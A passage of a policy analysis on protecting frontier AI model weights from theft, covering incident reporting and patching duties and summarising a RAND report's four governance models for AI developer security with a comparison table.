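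A developer must report an incident to the AI Office if it reasonably suspects one, even without proof. Under the code, incidents include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as copying. If the intruder reached the server but not the weights, it may be only a near miss. The developer would then have to update its report on the model if the incident seriously undermined its argument that the model's risks were acceptable.

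None of the five sets a deadline for the patch. Even the final report under the Cyber Resilience Act is due only after a fix exists, so it puts little pressure on a manufacturer to produce one. The developer might still have a deadline if its own framework sets one, or if the server belongs to a cloud service that FedRAMP has certified for government use.

Legislators have good reasons not to set a fixed patching deadline in law, since CISA's deadlines already fit AI clusters badly and any fixed deadline may soon look too slow. But without one, a regulator will find it hard to show that a company patched too late. Legislators could instead require each developer to set its own deadlines for patching systems that could give an attacker access to model weights, and to report confidentially to the regulator how often it meets them. Companies would be tempted to choose easy deadlines, though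 the regulator could at least compare them.

### RAND's four models for stronger compliance

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out four ways to improve security at US developers. They studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They found that a regime works less well if it is weak in any of four areas: the body that runs it, its security requirements, its checks or its enforcement. The state laws have penalties, and Illinois will add audits, but none sets common security requirements.

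| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and are most useful for comparing the options.

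Under the first model, Congress would pass a law and create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. The institute would inspect high-risk developers, test their systems by attacking them and, if necessary, suspend their operations. Of the four models, only this one could require every high-risk developer to withstand attacks by states. Mitch and colleagues expect it to cost the industry the most, and worry more generally that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep out small firms.

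Under the second, a developer would need authorisation before federal agencies could use its models. An outside assessor would audit the developer, and the government could withdraw the authorisation. The burden is lighter because a company can choose not to sell to the government. For the same reason, the government can't ask for too much without driving companies away. FedRAMP already works roughly like this for cloud services, so the government would have an existing programme to build on.

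Under the third model, an industry consortium would write the standards, certify the companies that meet them and publish a list of those certified. Its members know which measures are practical and might take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. But companies would have little reason to join other than their reputation, and the consortium might weaken its standards to attract them.

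The fourth model relies on companies to regulate themselves, with help from the government. Agencies could share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and test developers' defences. This help would be useful under any of the models, and companies could accept it without a new law, but it would not improve security at a developer that declined it.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether market incentives are enough, so they don't recommend a single one. For weight theft, market incentives are probably too weak. A developer loses money when someone steals its model, but other people would suffer most of the harm if the thief used it to make a weapon or attack a hospital. That favours government-enforced standards, at least for the most capable models.

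The main difficulty for the government would be knowing what to require. The SL5 standard is unfinished, so a law could not sensibly demand it yet. Congress could start with SL3 and with test attacks by the government, which don't depend on a finished standard. Authorisation for federal use would be quicker to introduce, but it might cover only the systems that serve federal customers, and the July intrusion began in a research environment that served no customers.
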